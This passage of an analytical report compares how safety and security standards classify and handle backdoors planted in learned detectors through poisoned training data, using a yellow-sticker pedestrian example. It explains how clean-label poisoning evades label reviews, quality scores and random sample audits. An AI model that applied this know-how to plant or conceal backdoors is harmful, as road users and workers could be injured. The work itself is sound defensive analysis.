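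A note in Ansys' list of the standards' vocabulary distinguishes performing a function as required from performing it as specified, so a failure can result from an incorrect specification. Avižienis and colleagues also allow for specification faults, where a service complies with its description but is still unacceptable. They add that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences.

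The image firm never touched the top-level requirements, such as SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians, which stays in force however badly somebody tampers with the images. The training data are therefore closer to a detailed design than to those requirements. The classification stays the same, since design faults cause systematic failures too, but the fault may go unnoticed. The only uncorrupted requirement left to check against is a percentage, and a detector that misses every pedestrian wearing a sticker still meets a 7% limit if few people wear stickers.

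### Malice in the 2004 taxonomy

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints. Five apply to any fault: whether it arises in development or use, originates inside or outside the system, has a natural or human cause, is in hardware or software, and is permanent or temporary. The other three apply to human-made faults: whether the people responsible meant harm, whether they acted deliberately, and whether the cause was accident or incompetence. Each viewpoint has two values, which gives 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely.

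The taxonomy classifies Trojan horses, logic bombs and trapdoors as development faults, alongside ordinary bugs. If a bribed annotator and a tired annotator each omit a bounding box, the two faults match on all five general viewpoints and differ in whether the annotator meant harm. Intent and capability subdivide only the non-malicious faults. The malicious class was added in a 1992 book that presented an earlier version of the taxonomy, and security later became a fuller part of the scheme. According to the 2004 paper, dependability researchers had learned that non-malicious faults were only part of the problem. The paper's description of the development environment includes faulty tools and developers who may have malicious objectives.

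Under the taxonomy, an accident with a backdoor also involves two faults. The backdoor is an internal fault. The sticker's appearance in front of the camera is an external fault, which does harm only because the backdoor is already there. The motives behind them can differ. An attacker may have put the sticker on the woman's bag to trigger the backdoor, or she may have put it there because she likes yellow.

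### The 2015 exchange

In March 2015, members of Bielefeld University's System Safety Mailing List were arguing about the words "fault", "failure" and related terms. Ladkin (2015) recommended the 2004 taxonomy, calling it in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* the result of decades of deliberation that nobody should dismiss lightly. In the same thread, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2015) asked whether all this was only a matter of terminology. He thought the effect on a safety case was profound if the probability of catastrophe depends mostly on how much somebody wants it to happen, and much less on how the engineers developed the system. He also asked whether IEC 61508 addressed the insider threat.

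Bertrand Ricque, a programme manager at the defence company Sagem, replied that it didn't yet. Ricque (2015) saw strong efforts to keep safety and security apart, "Probably for legal and liability issues." Ladkin agreed that the standard needed updating and said he was leading an informal working group on it, whose only other member was his doctoral student.

Discussion on the list returned to the subject in June, when Chris Hills called safety and security two sides of the same coin and proposed building on IEC 61508 for both. Thomas said he would be happy to, if the standard were adequate for safety. Ladkin (2015), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, then argued that once something makes a system do what its owners don't want, the system's properties determine the consequences in the same way whether it happened by accident or on purpose. An analyst can therefore take the usual diagram of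 which events cause which, assume that some event happens instead of giving it a probability, and trace the effects.

Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses one pedestrian in twenty, and that drivers left to themselves fail to brake in time for one in fifty. If these failures are independent, the car hits one in a thousand pedestrians who step out. To model the attack, the analyst sets the detector's miss probability to 1 and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. The car then hits one in fifty pedestrians wearing the sticker, twenty times the earlier rate.

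Bishop (2015), the chief scientist of the safety consultancy Adelard, accepted this and raised two differences. A conventional safety analysis covers a fairly fixed set of events, such as equipment breaking or the power going off, whereas people keep inventing new attacks on the same system. The likelihood of a chance event is also roughly constant, while that of a deliberate one varies and is hard to quantify.

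Bishop's first difference applies unevenly to a backdoor. After the car leaves the factory, the hidden behaviours in its detector stay fixed until somebody updates it, but the number of ways to insert such behaviours keeps growing, from buying up web domains to altering compilers. A supplier may check for every attack known at delivery and still leave open one that researchers publish a year later.

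Safety analysts often assume that unlikely events are independent of each other, but Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, points out that an attacker may be able to produce any pattern of unlikely events. In the example, the driver's one-in-fifty figure no longer holds, because an attacker would use the sticker at dusk, just beyond a bend, where perhaps half of all drivers would brake too late. Setting one event to "yes" is therefore not enough, because the other numbers in the diagram came from pedestrians who stepped out at ordinary moments.

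### Three readings of the same failure

There is a strong case that the failure is simply systematic. IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and this one is plainly not a hardware breakdown. It also meets both halves of the definition of a systematic failure. That definition rightly does not depend on motive, because motive isn't a property of the product. An engineer with the parameter file can establish that the detector ignores people with stickers, and can fix it, without learning who intended that. The brake supplier therefore owes the same care against sabotaged data as against any other development fault, and it can't avoid responsibility to the injured woman by saying that another department handles sabotage.

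The premise most open to challenge is that failures fall into two classes. Note 4 begins "In this standard", so a manufacturer could reply that the standard does not cover deliberate acts. Whether it does depends on its scope clauses. Even if the premise holds, the argument establishes only how the backdoor is classified and what duty follows, not whether the usual methods would find it.

The case for calling a deliberately inserted fault a security matter is that engineers classify failures in order to choose methods, and the methods against systematic failures assume honest mistakes. An annotator who forgets a box does so by accident, but an attacker can study the review procedure to learn which images the reviewers skip. Researchers devised clean-label attacks because reviewers look at labels. Bishop also pointed out that the likelihood of a deliberate act is hard to quantify. On this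 view, people who study attackers should handle the problem, and calling it a safety problem does harm because it suggests that the development process has already dealt with it.

The lack of a number for sabotage doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary software bug, because IEC 61508 doesn't claim to quantify systematic failures. The note to clause 3.5.6, which *Integrity*, a chapter comparing what different standards mean by that word, quotes in full, says that systematic safety integrity "cannot usually be quantified". Sabotage differs from a bug because the attacker adapts. That is a good reason to add security work, but not to drop the safety work, since somebody still has to decide what the car should do when its detector misses a person.

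The remaining reading is that the failure is systematic in its effect and adversarial in its cause, and so needs both a hazard analysis and a threat analysis. This combines Ladkin's point about consequences with Bishop's about likelihood. A hazard analysis can establish that a missed pedestrian may die, but not who could get altered images past the supplier. A threat analysis can rate the image firm's exposure to bribery, but the hazard analysis is still needed to establish what harm the bribery could lead to. Thomas concluded that no safety-related system is adequately safe unless it is also adequately secure. Ladkin's 2016 message *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* made the complementary point that safety functions can be perfect and uncompromised and still be insufficient against an intruder.

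Treating an inserted fault as both a safety and a security problem could produce two separate analyses that are never integrated. Ricque pictured safety work as the rows of a table, one for each safety function, and security work as its columns, such as firewalls and network zones. He strongly suspected that work would remain where they cross. A folder of labelled images is a good example of what would remain, because it is neither a safety function nor a network zone. Bloomfield and Netkachova expect a significant portion of a safety case to change when it takes security into account, and they list supply chain integrity among the areas that need more scrutiny.

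The combined reading seems the best of the three. Its claim that the failure is systematic follows from the standard's own words, but the need for a security analysis follows from facts about attackers, which those words do not cover.

### Hard cases

Two annotators at two image firms leave the same boxes off the same pictures. One mistook people with yellow stickers for the film crew, whom he thought he was supposed to skip. The other took a bribe. A customer of each firm trains a model on its pictures, with identical settings and the same random seed, and the two parameter files match bit for bit.

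The car trained on the careless annotator's labels and the car trained on the bribed annotator's labels will fail in the same situations, so under any reading of clause 3.6.6 either both failures are systematic or neither is. The difference is that someone knows about the bribed annotator's omission and can bring a yellow sticker to trigger the failure. Nobody knows about the careless annotator's omission, so the danger depends roughly on how many yellow stickers are already on the streets. Once anyone discovers the trigger, however, it can be "bought and sold, or given away", as *The Notion of Security Risk* remarks of exploits in general, and the innocent mistake then needs a security analysis.

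Investigators would check the labelling instructions if the fault was a mistake, and the bribed man's other deliveries if it was deliberate, but an engineer can't tell which it is when she finds the fault. If the company waits to learn the motive before deciding which department is responsible, the cars may stay on the road with the fault for a long time.

The bribed annotator is also hard to classify as a security matter, because he broke into nothing and labelling those pictures was his job. *Integrity* raises the same difficulty with an authorised maintainer who inserts malware. If integrity means the absence of unauthorised alterations, as it does for Avižienis and colleagues, one could argue that the system kept its integrity. The chapter therefore proposes testing whether the system's relevant behaviour has stayed the same. That test works for the maintainer, who changes a system that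 once worked, but it is less help with the annotator, whose detector never behaved in any other way. *Waking up to The Insider as a Safety-Critical Threat*, a conference paper, proposes that engineers assess insiders as part of normal engineering practice. It covers only deliberate and malicious acts, however, so its method would apply to the bribed annotator but not to a careless one.

Suppose most of a pedestrian detector's training pictures of delivery riders in yellow jackets came from one town, where the annotators drew boxes around the bicycles but not the riders. The detector learns that a yellow jacket means no pedestrian. It then behaves like a detector with a backdoor, although nobody chose the trigger.

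This accidental case is a systematic failure on any reading of IEC 61508, and it is a reason not to leave backdoors to security staff alone. If the same wrong behaviour is a safety problem when it arises by coincidence, safety staff already have to look for it, and the same search will turn up planted backdoors. The case is harder to classify under ISO 26262, which defines faults as abnormal conditions, because the engineers followed their plan on data that they had accepted. One could call the town's labelling abnormal, or one could say that nothing malfunctioned and the detector was not good enough, which moves the problem to the companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality. Deliberate poisoning does not raise this doubt, because an attacker's alterations are abnormal under either view.

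A brake supplier builds in a command, sent over the mobile network, that turns off the emergency braking, so that it can deal with customers who don't pay. It doesn't tell the vehicle maker. The case involves no data, learning or outsider.

The command leads deterministically to the failure and the cure is a modification, so the definition fits. It is doubtful whether there has been a failure, though, because the function worked as its designers intended. The car did fail if it is judged by "as required" rather than "as specified", since the vehicle maker required brakes that work. Under the 2004 taxonomy the switch would probably be a deliberate but non-malicious fault, a class that covers bad decisions made for economic or other reasons. If the supplier had intended harm, the switch would be a trapdoor or a logic bomb. The supplier may have followed every development procedure and kept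 complete records, since a process for finding mistakes gives no reason to reject a feature that somebody ordered.

Disclosure would have changed most of this. A vehicle maker that knew of the switch would have had to consider in its hazard analysis what happens if the command arrives at 100 km/h. The backdoor also defeats the safety process because one party knows something about the component that the others don't.

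### Whether a SIL is evidence against an adversary

If a deliberately inserted fault is classed as systematic, the integrity levels apply to it. But a braking system developed to the highest level is not necessarily the best protected against sabotage.

Rigour works against mistakes because each added review catches some of those that earlier reviews missed. If three reviews each catch 80% of the missing boxes, and their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the missing boxes get past all three. But an attacker who knows what the reviewers look for will choose a change that none of them would notice, such as altering a picture but keeping its label correct. Close to 100% of these changes get through, and a fourth review of the same type would not help.

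Integrity levels depend on assumptions about chance. ISO 26262 determines them from severity, controllability and exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. An attacker can choose a rare situation and a moment when the driver can't brake. A level that is low because the circumstances are rare therefore doesn't show that an attack would be unlikely or mild.

IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as a probability, so a backdoor can leave it almost unchanged. If one pedestrian in a million carries the sticker, planting the backdoor lowers the detector's overall success rate by less than one in a million. *Integrity* objects to the definition on similar grounds, since someone could alter the code without changing the probability, and integrity would then be unchanged under the standard's definition.

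Some of the rigour used to prevent mistakes also helps against deliberate faults. Records of who changed which file help against an attacker, provided that he can't edit them. Requiring different people to build and test a model also helps, because an attacker may then need accomplices in both groups. These measures are useful to the extent that they limit what any one person can do unseen, whatever his motives. A customer can infer from a high SIL that the supplier worked carefully and would probably have found a tired annotator's omissions. To judge the risk from a bribed annotator, the customer would need information that the SIL doesn't provide, namely how many people the annotator had to get past and whether any of them could have recognised what he did.

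## What safety and security standards say about poisoning

The definition of a systematic failure covers a planted backdoor but doesn't require anyone to look for one. The standards' scope clauses and requirements for hazard analysis determine whether a brake supplier can treat sabotage as outside its safety work.

### Malevolent action in the hazard analysis

IEC 61508-1 sets no requirements for the security policies and services that a safety-related system may need, such as passwords and firewalls (clause 1.2 m). But *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a chapter that collects the security clauses of the two standards, shows that a manufacturer can't claim the standard leaves out deliberate acts. Clause 7.4.2.3 requires engineers to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including fault conditions, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised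 action".

The standard requires engineers to determine the hazards ("shall") but only recommends the security steps that follow ("should"). If engineers find that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse it. Under clause 7.5.2.2, they should then analyse vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements. Notes to both clauses refer to IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial security, for the method.

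A factory robot might stop when a camera detects a worker, using a detector trained on pictures from the same image firm that supplied the car's. The safety engineer lists the hazard that the robot hits somebody, then considers how a malevolent person could cause it. He could cut the camera cable, break into the control network or alter the training pictures. Whether she includes the pictures depends on what she regards as reasonably foreseeable, and the clause gives no threshold, so two competent engineers could decide differently. Researchers have published attacks of this kind since at least 2017, and Carlini and colleagues put the cost of one at $60, but nobody has publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in a safety-related product.

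Timing is also a difficulty. The clause concerns the hazards of the equipment (here the robot) and its control system, which engineers analyse before they design the safety functions. At that stage the project has no detector and no image supplier. Poisoning becomes possible only when somebody decides to train the stopping function on bought images, so the team has to reopen its hazard analysis then.

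The chapter finds only one security clause in the software part, IEC 61508-3. The clause, in the annex on safety manuals, requires the manual for a software element to include details of any security measures that the supplier may have taken against listed threats, so a supplier that took none has nothing to report. The chapter concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to ensure cybersecurity. It compares the standard with weaknesses that the British institute Chatham House recorded at nuclear power plants in 2015, including insiders who introduce malware and software updates that contain it, and argues that the required measures would eliminate none of them. This is a severe test, because a general safety standard can reasonably leave such measures to security specialists. The main weakness is that the standard only recommends the step from the safety analysis to the security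 analysis.

The process industry has a firmer rule. Clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511-1 requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system, which is the equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when the process becomes dangerous. The assessment must describe the threats, their consequences and their likelihood, and it must consider design and implementation as well as operation, so it covers tampering during development. The threats range from intentional attacks on hardware and programs to "unintended events resulting from human error", so the same assessment would cover both bribed and careless annotators, and nobody would need to know the motive first.

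The clause does not mention training data, but its list of targets is open, and a parameter file plausibly counts as a program or related software. Note 2 states that the plant's owner or operator, rather than the supplier, typically has the information needed for the assessment, and that the duty can then fall on the owner. This makes sense for network connections and door keys, but not for training data. For example, an owner who buys a learned detector that recognises gas leaks on camera and shuts off the feed to a reactor can describe the plant's firewall in detail but would not know who labelled the pictures of leaks. The note applies only where the owner has the information, so the supplier could still owe this part of the assessment, though both parties may overlook this.

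### What a wider hazard analysis finds

In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues attribute the neglect of security to the limited scope of functional safety standards, which they describe as essentially restricted to failures and some foreseeable misuse. That description fits common practice better than it fits clause 7.4.2.3, which they also mention. They warn that, because companies work towards the certificate, a product can pass certification and remain open to attack even when neither the safety team nor the security team has made a mistake.

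They tried a wider analysis on vehicles that carry material through an underground mine. An operator above ground can drive some of the vehicles remotely while gases from blasting still fill the tunnels. They first analysed the hazards in the usual way, under the machinery standard IEC 62061. Then they extended the system description to cover the people and interfaces that could affect it, including subcontractors and the company's own staff, and considered tampering during development. This revealed hazards that the usual analysis had missed because it did not treat their causes as failures. The people who devised the method also applied it, and the paper neither lists nor counts these hazards, so it does not show how large the gap is.

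Hänninen and colleagues then assigned safety integrity levels to the new hazards using the ordinary scheme. That scheme uses the expected rate and probability of the hazardous event, and Bishop and Ladkin doubt that anyone can supply these figures for a deliberate act.

The car industry's scheme has the same difficulty. In the ASIL table reproduced in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), an event that may kill and that the driver can hardly control gets ASIL D if the situation is common, but only ASIL A if it is very rare. If the driver can easily control the event, as SMIRK's developers judged for a missed pedestrian, the very rare case gets no ASIL, only ordinary quality management. A team that entered "pedestrian with a yellow sticker" as a separate event could therefore apply the least demanding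 development rules to the case an attacker had chosen. It is better to rate the missed pedestrian in general and treat the sticker as one possible cause.

### Vehicle standards and the place where training happens

Car makers do their security work under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from concept to decommissioning. The pedestrian detector is a component of such a system, so a backdoor in it is in scope. The standard defines an asset as any object that has value or contributes to value. This definition is broad enough to include training pictures, so a threat analysis can include the bribed annotator.

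Training, however, takes place outside the car. Clause 4 allows engineers to consider systems external to the vehicle, such as back-end servers, but puts them out of scope, and that includes the rented computers that train the detector. Yet requirement RQ-05-14 obliges the organisation to manage any tool that can influence a component's cybersecurity. A training script influences the detector at least as much as the static checkers and flash writers that the standard gives as examples, so the requirement covers the script even though the computer it runs on is out of scope. Managing a tool can mean controlling who uses it or checking that it is authentic, but neither would reveal that a genuine script was training the detector on poisoned pictures.

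The standard also recommends keeping work products under an information security system, for example on a server that protects them from unauthorised changes. Work products are the results of cybersecurity activities, such as threat analyses and audit reports, so the recommendation does not cover labelled training pictures. A supplier could follow it fully and still leave those pictures on an open drive. A good threat analysis should prevent that, but only if its writers consider the pictures.

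Pretrained models fit a little better because they resemble off-the-shelf components. Such a component, for example an open-source library, is not developed for a particular customer and can be used without modification. ISO/SAE 21434 does not assume that the component's makers followed the standard, and whoever integrates it may have to examine it much as they would a reused part, including for attacks that became known after its release. A network from a public repository has the same uncertain origin, but the brake supplier changes its parameters by fine-tuning, so strictly speaking it is no longer an unmodified component.

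Requirement RQ-05-05 requires the organisation to maintain communication channels between cybersecurity and related fields, including functional safety, so that they can exchange information, for instance on threats and hazards or on conflicting requirements. It doesn't specify which team checks the labelled images.

For safety, car makers have ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which applies to systems that use AI. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements in the vehicle, such as a trained model. Its scope does not mention intent or attacks. The yellow-sticker backdoor is in scope whether one counts it as a systematic error, because it has a definite cause, or as an output insufficiency, looking only at what the detector gets wrong.

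It is less clear how an engineer would learn of the backdoor. ISO's introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262 and SOTIF, which the document extends. SOTIF excludes deliberate attacks, so engineers could only consider the backdoor under ISO 26262, as a possible systematic fault. The introduction's table of related publications covers AI vocabulary, functional safety, SOTIF and automated driving, but lists no security standard. The clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 on datasets and on confidence in development tools may help engineers catch some poisoned data, whatever the cause. But the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as a model that the image firm might use to draw boxes for a person to glance over.

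Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give an example of requirements under ISO/PAS 8800 for a component that judges whether a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The nine requirements include at most one wrong classification in ten hours, accuracy that differs by at most two percentage points between regions or between wet and dry roads, and the combined use of satellite positioning, camera and radar. The team considered drifting sensors, camera noise, bad weather and outdated maps. The example includes no attacker, and a version with a backdoor could meet the accuracy limits as long as the trigger did not appear. The requirement to combine sensors would still help against a tampered camera network, although the team wrote it with sensor faults in mind.

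The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) finds that car safety standards give data far less explicit importance than general AI safety standards do. This is a fair description of ISO 26262 and SOTIF, but less so of ISO/PAS 8800, which has a whole clause on datasets.

### Staying safe under attack without controlling the attacker

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in any industry. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Clause 8.5 in the Bureau of Indian Standards text refers to ordinary security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and IEC 62443, for malicious inputs that break the running software, for example by overflowing its memory. It states that existing standards are not sufficient for malicious inputs that leave the software working properly but make the model compute a wrong answer.

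Note 1 to the clause limits the report to achieving functional safety "even in the presence of an AI-specific security threat" and does not cover how to control malevolent action. Poisoning still comes up twice afterwards. Clause 8.5.3 describes the injection of malicious data during training, which it calls "model poisoning", and mentions protecting data collection as a known issue but gives no method. Clause 10.3.5 warns companies training on rented computers that preventing leaks, for instance by encrypting their data, is not enough. An attacker designs poisoned data "to circumvent local testing", so the network behaves correctly on normal test data while the problem stays hidden.

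The report therefore excludes the control of sabotage and also explains why the customer's usual evidence can't rule it out. The two statements are consistent if the report leaves the prevention of sabotage to others but still covers its effects on safety. Other people then have to stop the attacker from altering the pictures, and the safety engineer has to keep the robot from hitting anyone if they fail. Clause 8.5.2 supports this reading because it recommends supervision functions that take over when they detect a safety problem. On this reading, the remark about local testing means that the safety engineer should not treat a passed test as proof that the data were clean.

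Some of the advice crosses that boundary. Clause 10.3.5 also recommends configuration control of the data, including its provenance and who has access to it, and access rights are a control on malevolent action. A safety engineer could cite Note 1 as a reason to skip the access controls, and a security engineer might never see the recommendation because the report is written for the developers of safety-related systems.

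A more serious objection is that a machine can stay safe under attack only if some part of it detects that something has gone wrong. When the robot's detector has learned to ignore people with yellow stickers, it reports an empty floor, and nothing in its output shows the error. A light curtain that stops the robot when anyone crosses it would still work, because it doesn't depend on the detector, so the position in Note 1 is reasonable for a cell that has one. Where the learned component is the only means of detecting a worker, safety depends on keeping the training data clean, which the report excludes.

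Notes 2 and 3 add that the properties that protect against malicious inputs are "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety. Clause 8.5 gives no example, but one could be a robot that refuses to load a parameter file without a valid signature. This protects the robot against a tampered file, but may also leave it without a working person detector after a faulty update. Somebody has to decide what the robot should do then, and the report refers such conflicts to considerations at a higher level of the system.

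Poisoning also affects how a component is classified under the report. Class I covers AI technology that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, Class II covers technology that needs additional methods, and Class III covers technology for which no known methods are adequate. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. A note lists security among the factors highly relevant to this classification and refers to clause 8.5, so a team classifying its detector has to consider poisoning. If the team concluded that no known method gives enough assurance against a backdoor, the detector would belong in Class III, for which there is no known appropriate set of requirements, according to the report.

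The report suggests applying process FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) to training, which means listing how each step could go wrong and what would follow. The stated purpose is to find sources of bias and limitation, but a team could also use the analysis to raise poisoning early. Adding a row for deliberately wrong labels would take almost no extra work.

### Standards that name poisoning

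European rules are more explicit. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard, prEN 18282, to support it. The May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, lists both data poisoning and model poisoning in its scope. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and suppliers of other systems could use it voluntarily.

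The draft groups measures against each kind of poisoning under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For the yellow sticker, these might mean vetting the image firm, searching its delivery for odd patterns, halting the release if a search finds something, retraining without the bad pictures, and limiting what the car does based on the detector's output in the meantime. Clause 11.4 covers testing for resistance to poisoning, which is separate from the tests with deceptive inputs in clause 11.5. None of the safety standards above has an equivalent heading in the clauses discussed here.

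The draft defines data poisoning as an attack that manipulates a model's training data. It defines model poisoning as the intentional manipulation of elements such as parameters, architectures, training processes or pretrained components, and a note adds that this can introduce backdoors. The image firm's missing boxes would be data poisoning, and a backdoor uploaded with a pretrained network would be model poisoning. TR 5469 uses "model poisoning" for tampered data, so engineers who work with both documents need to agree on terms. A tampered compiler is harder to classify because it acts after training and changes neither the parameters nor the pretrained component, and the draft leaves conventional software security to other standards.

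A *model flaw*, by contrast, is a weakness in the design, architecture, configuration or implementation of a model. According to a note, flaws exist independently of external attacks. For example, if an extra connection makes a network fail when a checkerboard appears in the picture, it is model poisoning if an attacker added the connection and a flaw if a designer left it in by mistake. However, the definition describes a weakness "that is exploited", which would exclude a weakness that nobody has used yet. The note makes more sense, since the draft also has measures to prevent and detect flaws.

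The careless annotator's missing boxes don't count as data poisoning, because there was no attacker, or as a flaw, because the definition of a flaw doesn't mention training data. The rules on data governance cover them instead, and the draft expressly does not replace those rules. A company could therefore have two teams searching the same pictures, one for attacks and one for mistakes, or each team could assume that the other was doing it. IEC 61511 avoids this split by using a single assessment for attacks and human error.

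The duties in the draft fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The draft's wider category of "operators" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A firm that only sells labelled pictures is not an operator, so the provider has to obtain its cooperation in some other way. The aim in the introduction is resilience against "unauthorized third parties", which describes a hacker better than an annotator who was authorised to edit the file.

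The draft's principles state that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and that a provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if it justifies this in the technical documentation. This is realistic, but a safety engineer who receives a declaration of conformity still has to read what the provider did about poisoning, because compliance with the draft does not guarantee an unpoisoned model.

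None of this is in force yet. The committee submitted the draft for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment, on 7 May 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN, invited comments until 15 July, and the catalogue entry in mid-2026 gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Products that follow the standard will be presumed to conform to the Act only once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. The draft takes its definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security that was itself still a draft in May. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that the technique "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in IEC 61508-3 is under review for future editions.

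Another European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, has already been published and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Data poisoning is among the risks it addresses, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. The AI Standards Hub, which helped to coordinate the British consultation on the standard, says it clarifies the roles of developers, system operators and data custodians. The data custodian role is useful here because someone between the image firm and the training computer would at least be named as responsible for the data.

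### Who has to act

The table shows how each document treats poisoning and where a gap remains. The second column covers the scope, definitions and clauses discussed above.

| Document | Does it name poisoning? | Who must act | What it leaves unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508:2010 | No, but malevolent action belongs in the hazard analysis | The engineers who analyse hazards | The security measures themselves, and a firm duty to analyse the threat |
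| IEC 61511-1:2016 | No, but attacks during design and implementation count | Whoever has the information, typically the plant owner | Who investigates the origin of training data that the owner has never seen |
| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | No | The vehicle maker and its suppliers, through the threat analysis | The training computers, and the protection of training pictures as such |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | No | The developers of the AI elements in the vehicle | The hazard analysis, and any explicit link to a security standard |
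| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Yes, in clauses 8.5.3 and 10.3.5 | Nobody, since it is only informative | Control of the attacker |
| prEN 18282 (draft, May 2026) | Yes, as data poisoning and model poisoning | The provider | Honest labelling mistakes, conventional software security, and the data supplier's own duties |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, as data poisoning | Developers, system operators and data custodians | The analysis of injuries, which a security baseline leaves to safety engineers |

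## Whether data-quality controls catch poisoned data

A brake supplier would check the image firm's pictures even if it had never heard of poisoning, because annotators make mistakes and files get damaged. Most of these checks are meant to find accidental defects. Each one relies on an assumption about defects, for instance that they occur at random or that a reviewer can see them. An attacker who knows the check can often make that assumption false.

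### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a dataset life cycle in which engineers write requirements, design and build the dataset, verify it against those requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates the binding requirements. A safety analysis must identify the dataset's "insufficiencies", their root causes and whether they could violate a safety requirement, and engineers must then specify countermeasures.

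That wording doesn't limit root causes to accidents, so a team could list a bribed annotator as one. But "insufficiency" suggests that something is missing from the data, and a dataset can contain everything it should plus a hundred poisoned images.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Qualcomm, lists the properties that engineers should check: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Engineers can look for problems by going through guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" and asking what each would mean for the dataset. "Less" might lead them to notice that there are few pictures of pedestrians at night. "Wrong" might lead them to look for missing bounding boxes, but probably not for boxes missing only from people with yellow stickers.

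Hawkins works through the clause for a stop-sign detector trained on about 52,000 pictures of German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Suppose an attacker has slipped in pictures like those of Gu and colleagues, in which a stop sign carries a yellow square and the label of a speed limit. Hawkins gives five example requirements, and the poisoned pictures can pass all of them:

- The pictures must resemble those from the car's own camera, and these do.
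- They must show only signs used on British roads. The team removes foreign signs, but stop signs stay.
- Each box must contain the whole sign. The attacker has left the box alone and changed the class.
- Every type of sign must appear equally often. The team discards surplus speed-limit pictures, and on average the poisoned ones go in the same proportion as the clean ones.
- The data must cover each viable combination of weather, lighting, obscuration and damage. A yellow square on a sign might count as obscuration or minor damage, so the poisoned pictures could even help to meet this requirement.

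Hawkins limits the example to shortcomings of the learned component itself, so it doesn't show a failed attempt to stop an attacker. It does show the assumption behind a coverage check, that danger comes from images missing from the dataset.

Verification can miss poisoned pictures in the same way. One requirement in the Qualcomm paper calls for at least 10,000 pictures, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. This would catch an export that lost 1,500 annotation files. But a street scene in which five pedestrians have boxes and one woman doesn't would normally count as annotated. Another requirement rejects any pedestrian who is more than 70% hidden. The test for it also rejects a pedestrian recorded as exactly 70% hidden if the figure is wrong, but a program that reads only the annotation file can't detect the error.

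Independence is the most useful data-quality property against poisoning. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as preventing information from leaking between datasets through their sources or collection methods. If the brake supplier sets aside part of the image firm's delivery for testing, the test set will include some of the pictures with missing boxes. On those pictures, a detector that ignores women with yellow stickers scores as correct, and one that finds them is marked wrong. Test pictures from another firm would avoid these scoring errors, but they would expose the backdoor only if some of them showed yellow stickers.

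### Quality scores

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. The parts listed in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* include ones on quality measures, a process framework and a governance framework. A quality measure is typically a proportion, such as the share of records with no missing fields or the share of labels that are correct.

Suppose honest annotators mislabel 10,000 of a million pictures, and an attacker mislabels another 100. The error rate rises from 1.00% to 1.01%. A supplier that accepts error rates below 2% would accept both datasets, and probably couldn't measure the difference.

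The proportion of bad data is a reasonable guide to the harm from accidental errors, because errors scattered over many kinds of picture don't train the network toward any particular behaviour, and their harm grows roughly with their number. It is less useful for poisoned data, because the attacker's 100 pictures all train the network toward the same behaviour. For language models, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text, but a quality score measures the share.

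### Auditing a random sample

The usual way to check labels is to have people look at a random sample. In Hawkins's example, the company trains its labelling staff and then samples their work to see whether the boxes are accurate.

With 100 poisoned pictures among 1,000,000, a sample of n pictures contains at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − 100/1,000,000)^n

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider can poison 0.01% of a dataset. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 pictures has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of including at least one poisoned picture. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditors need to sample about 30,000 pictures.

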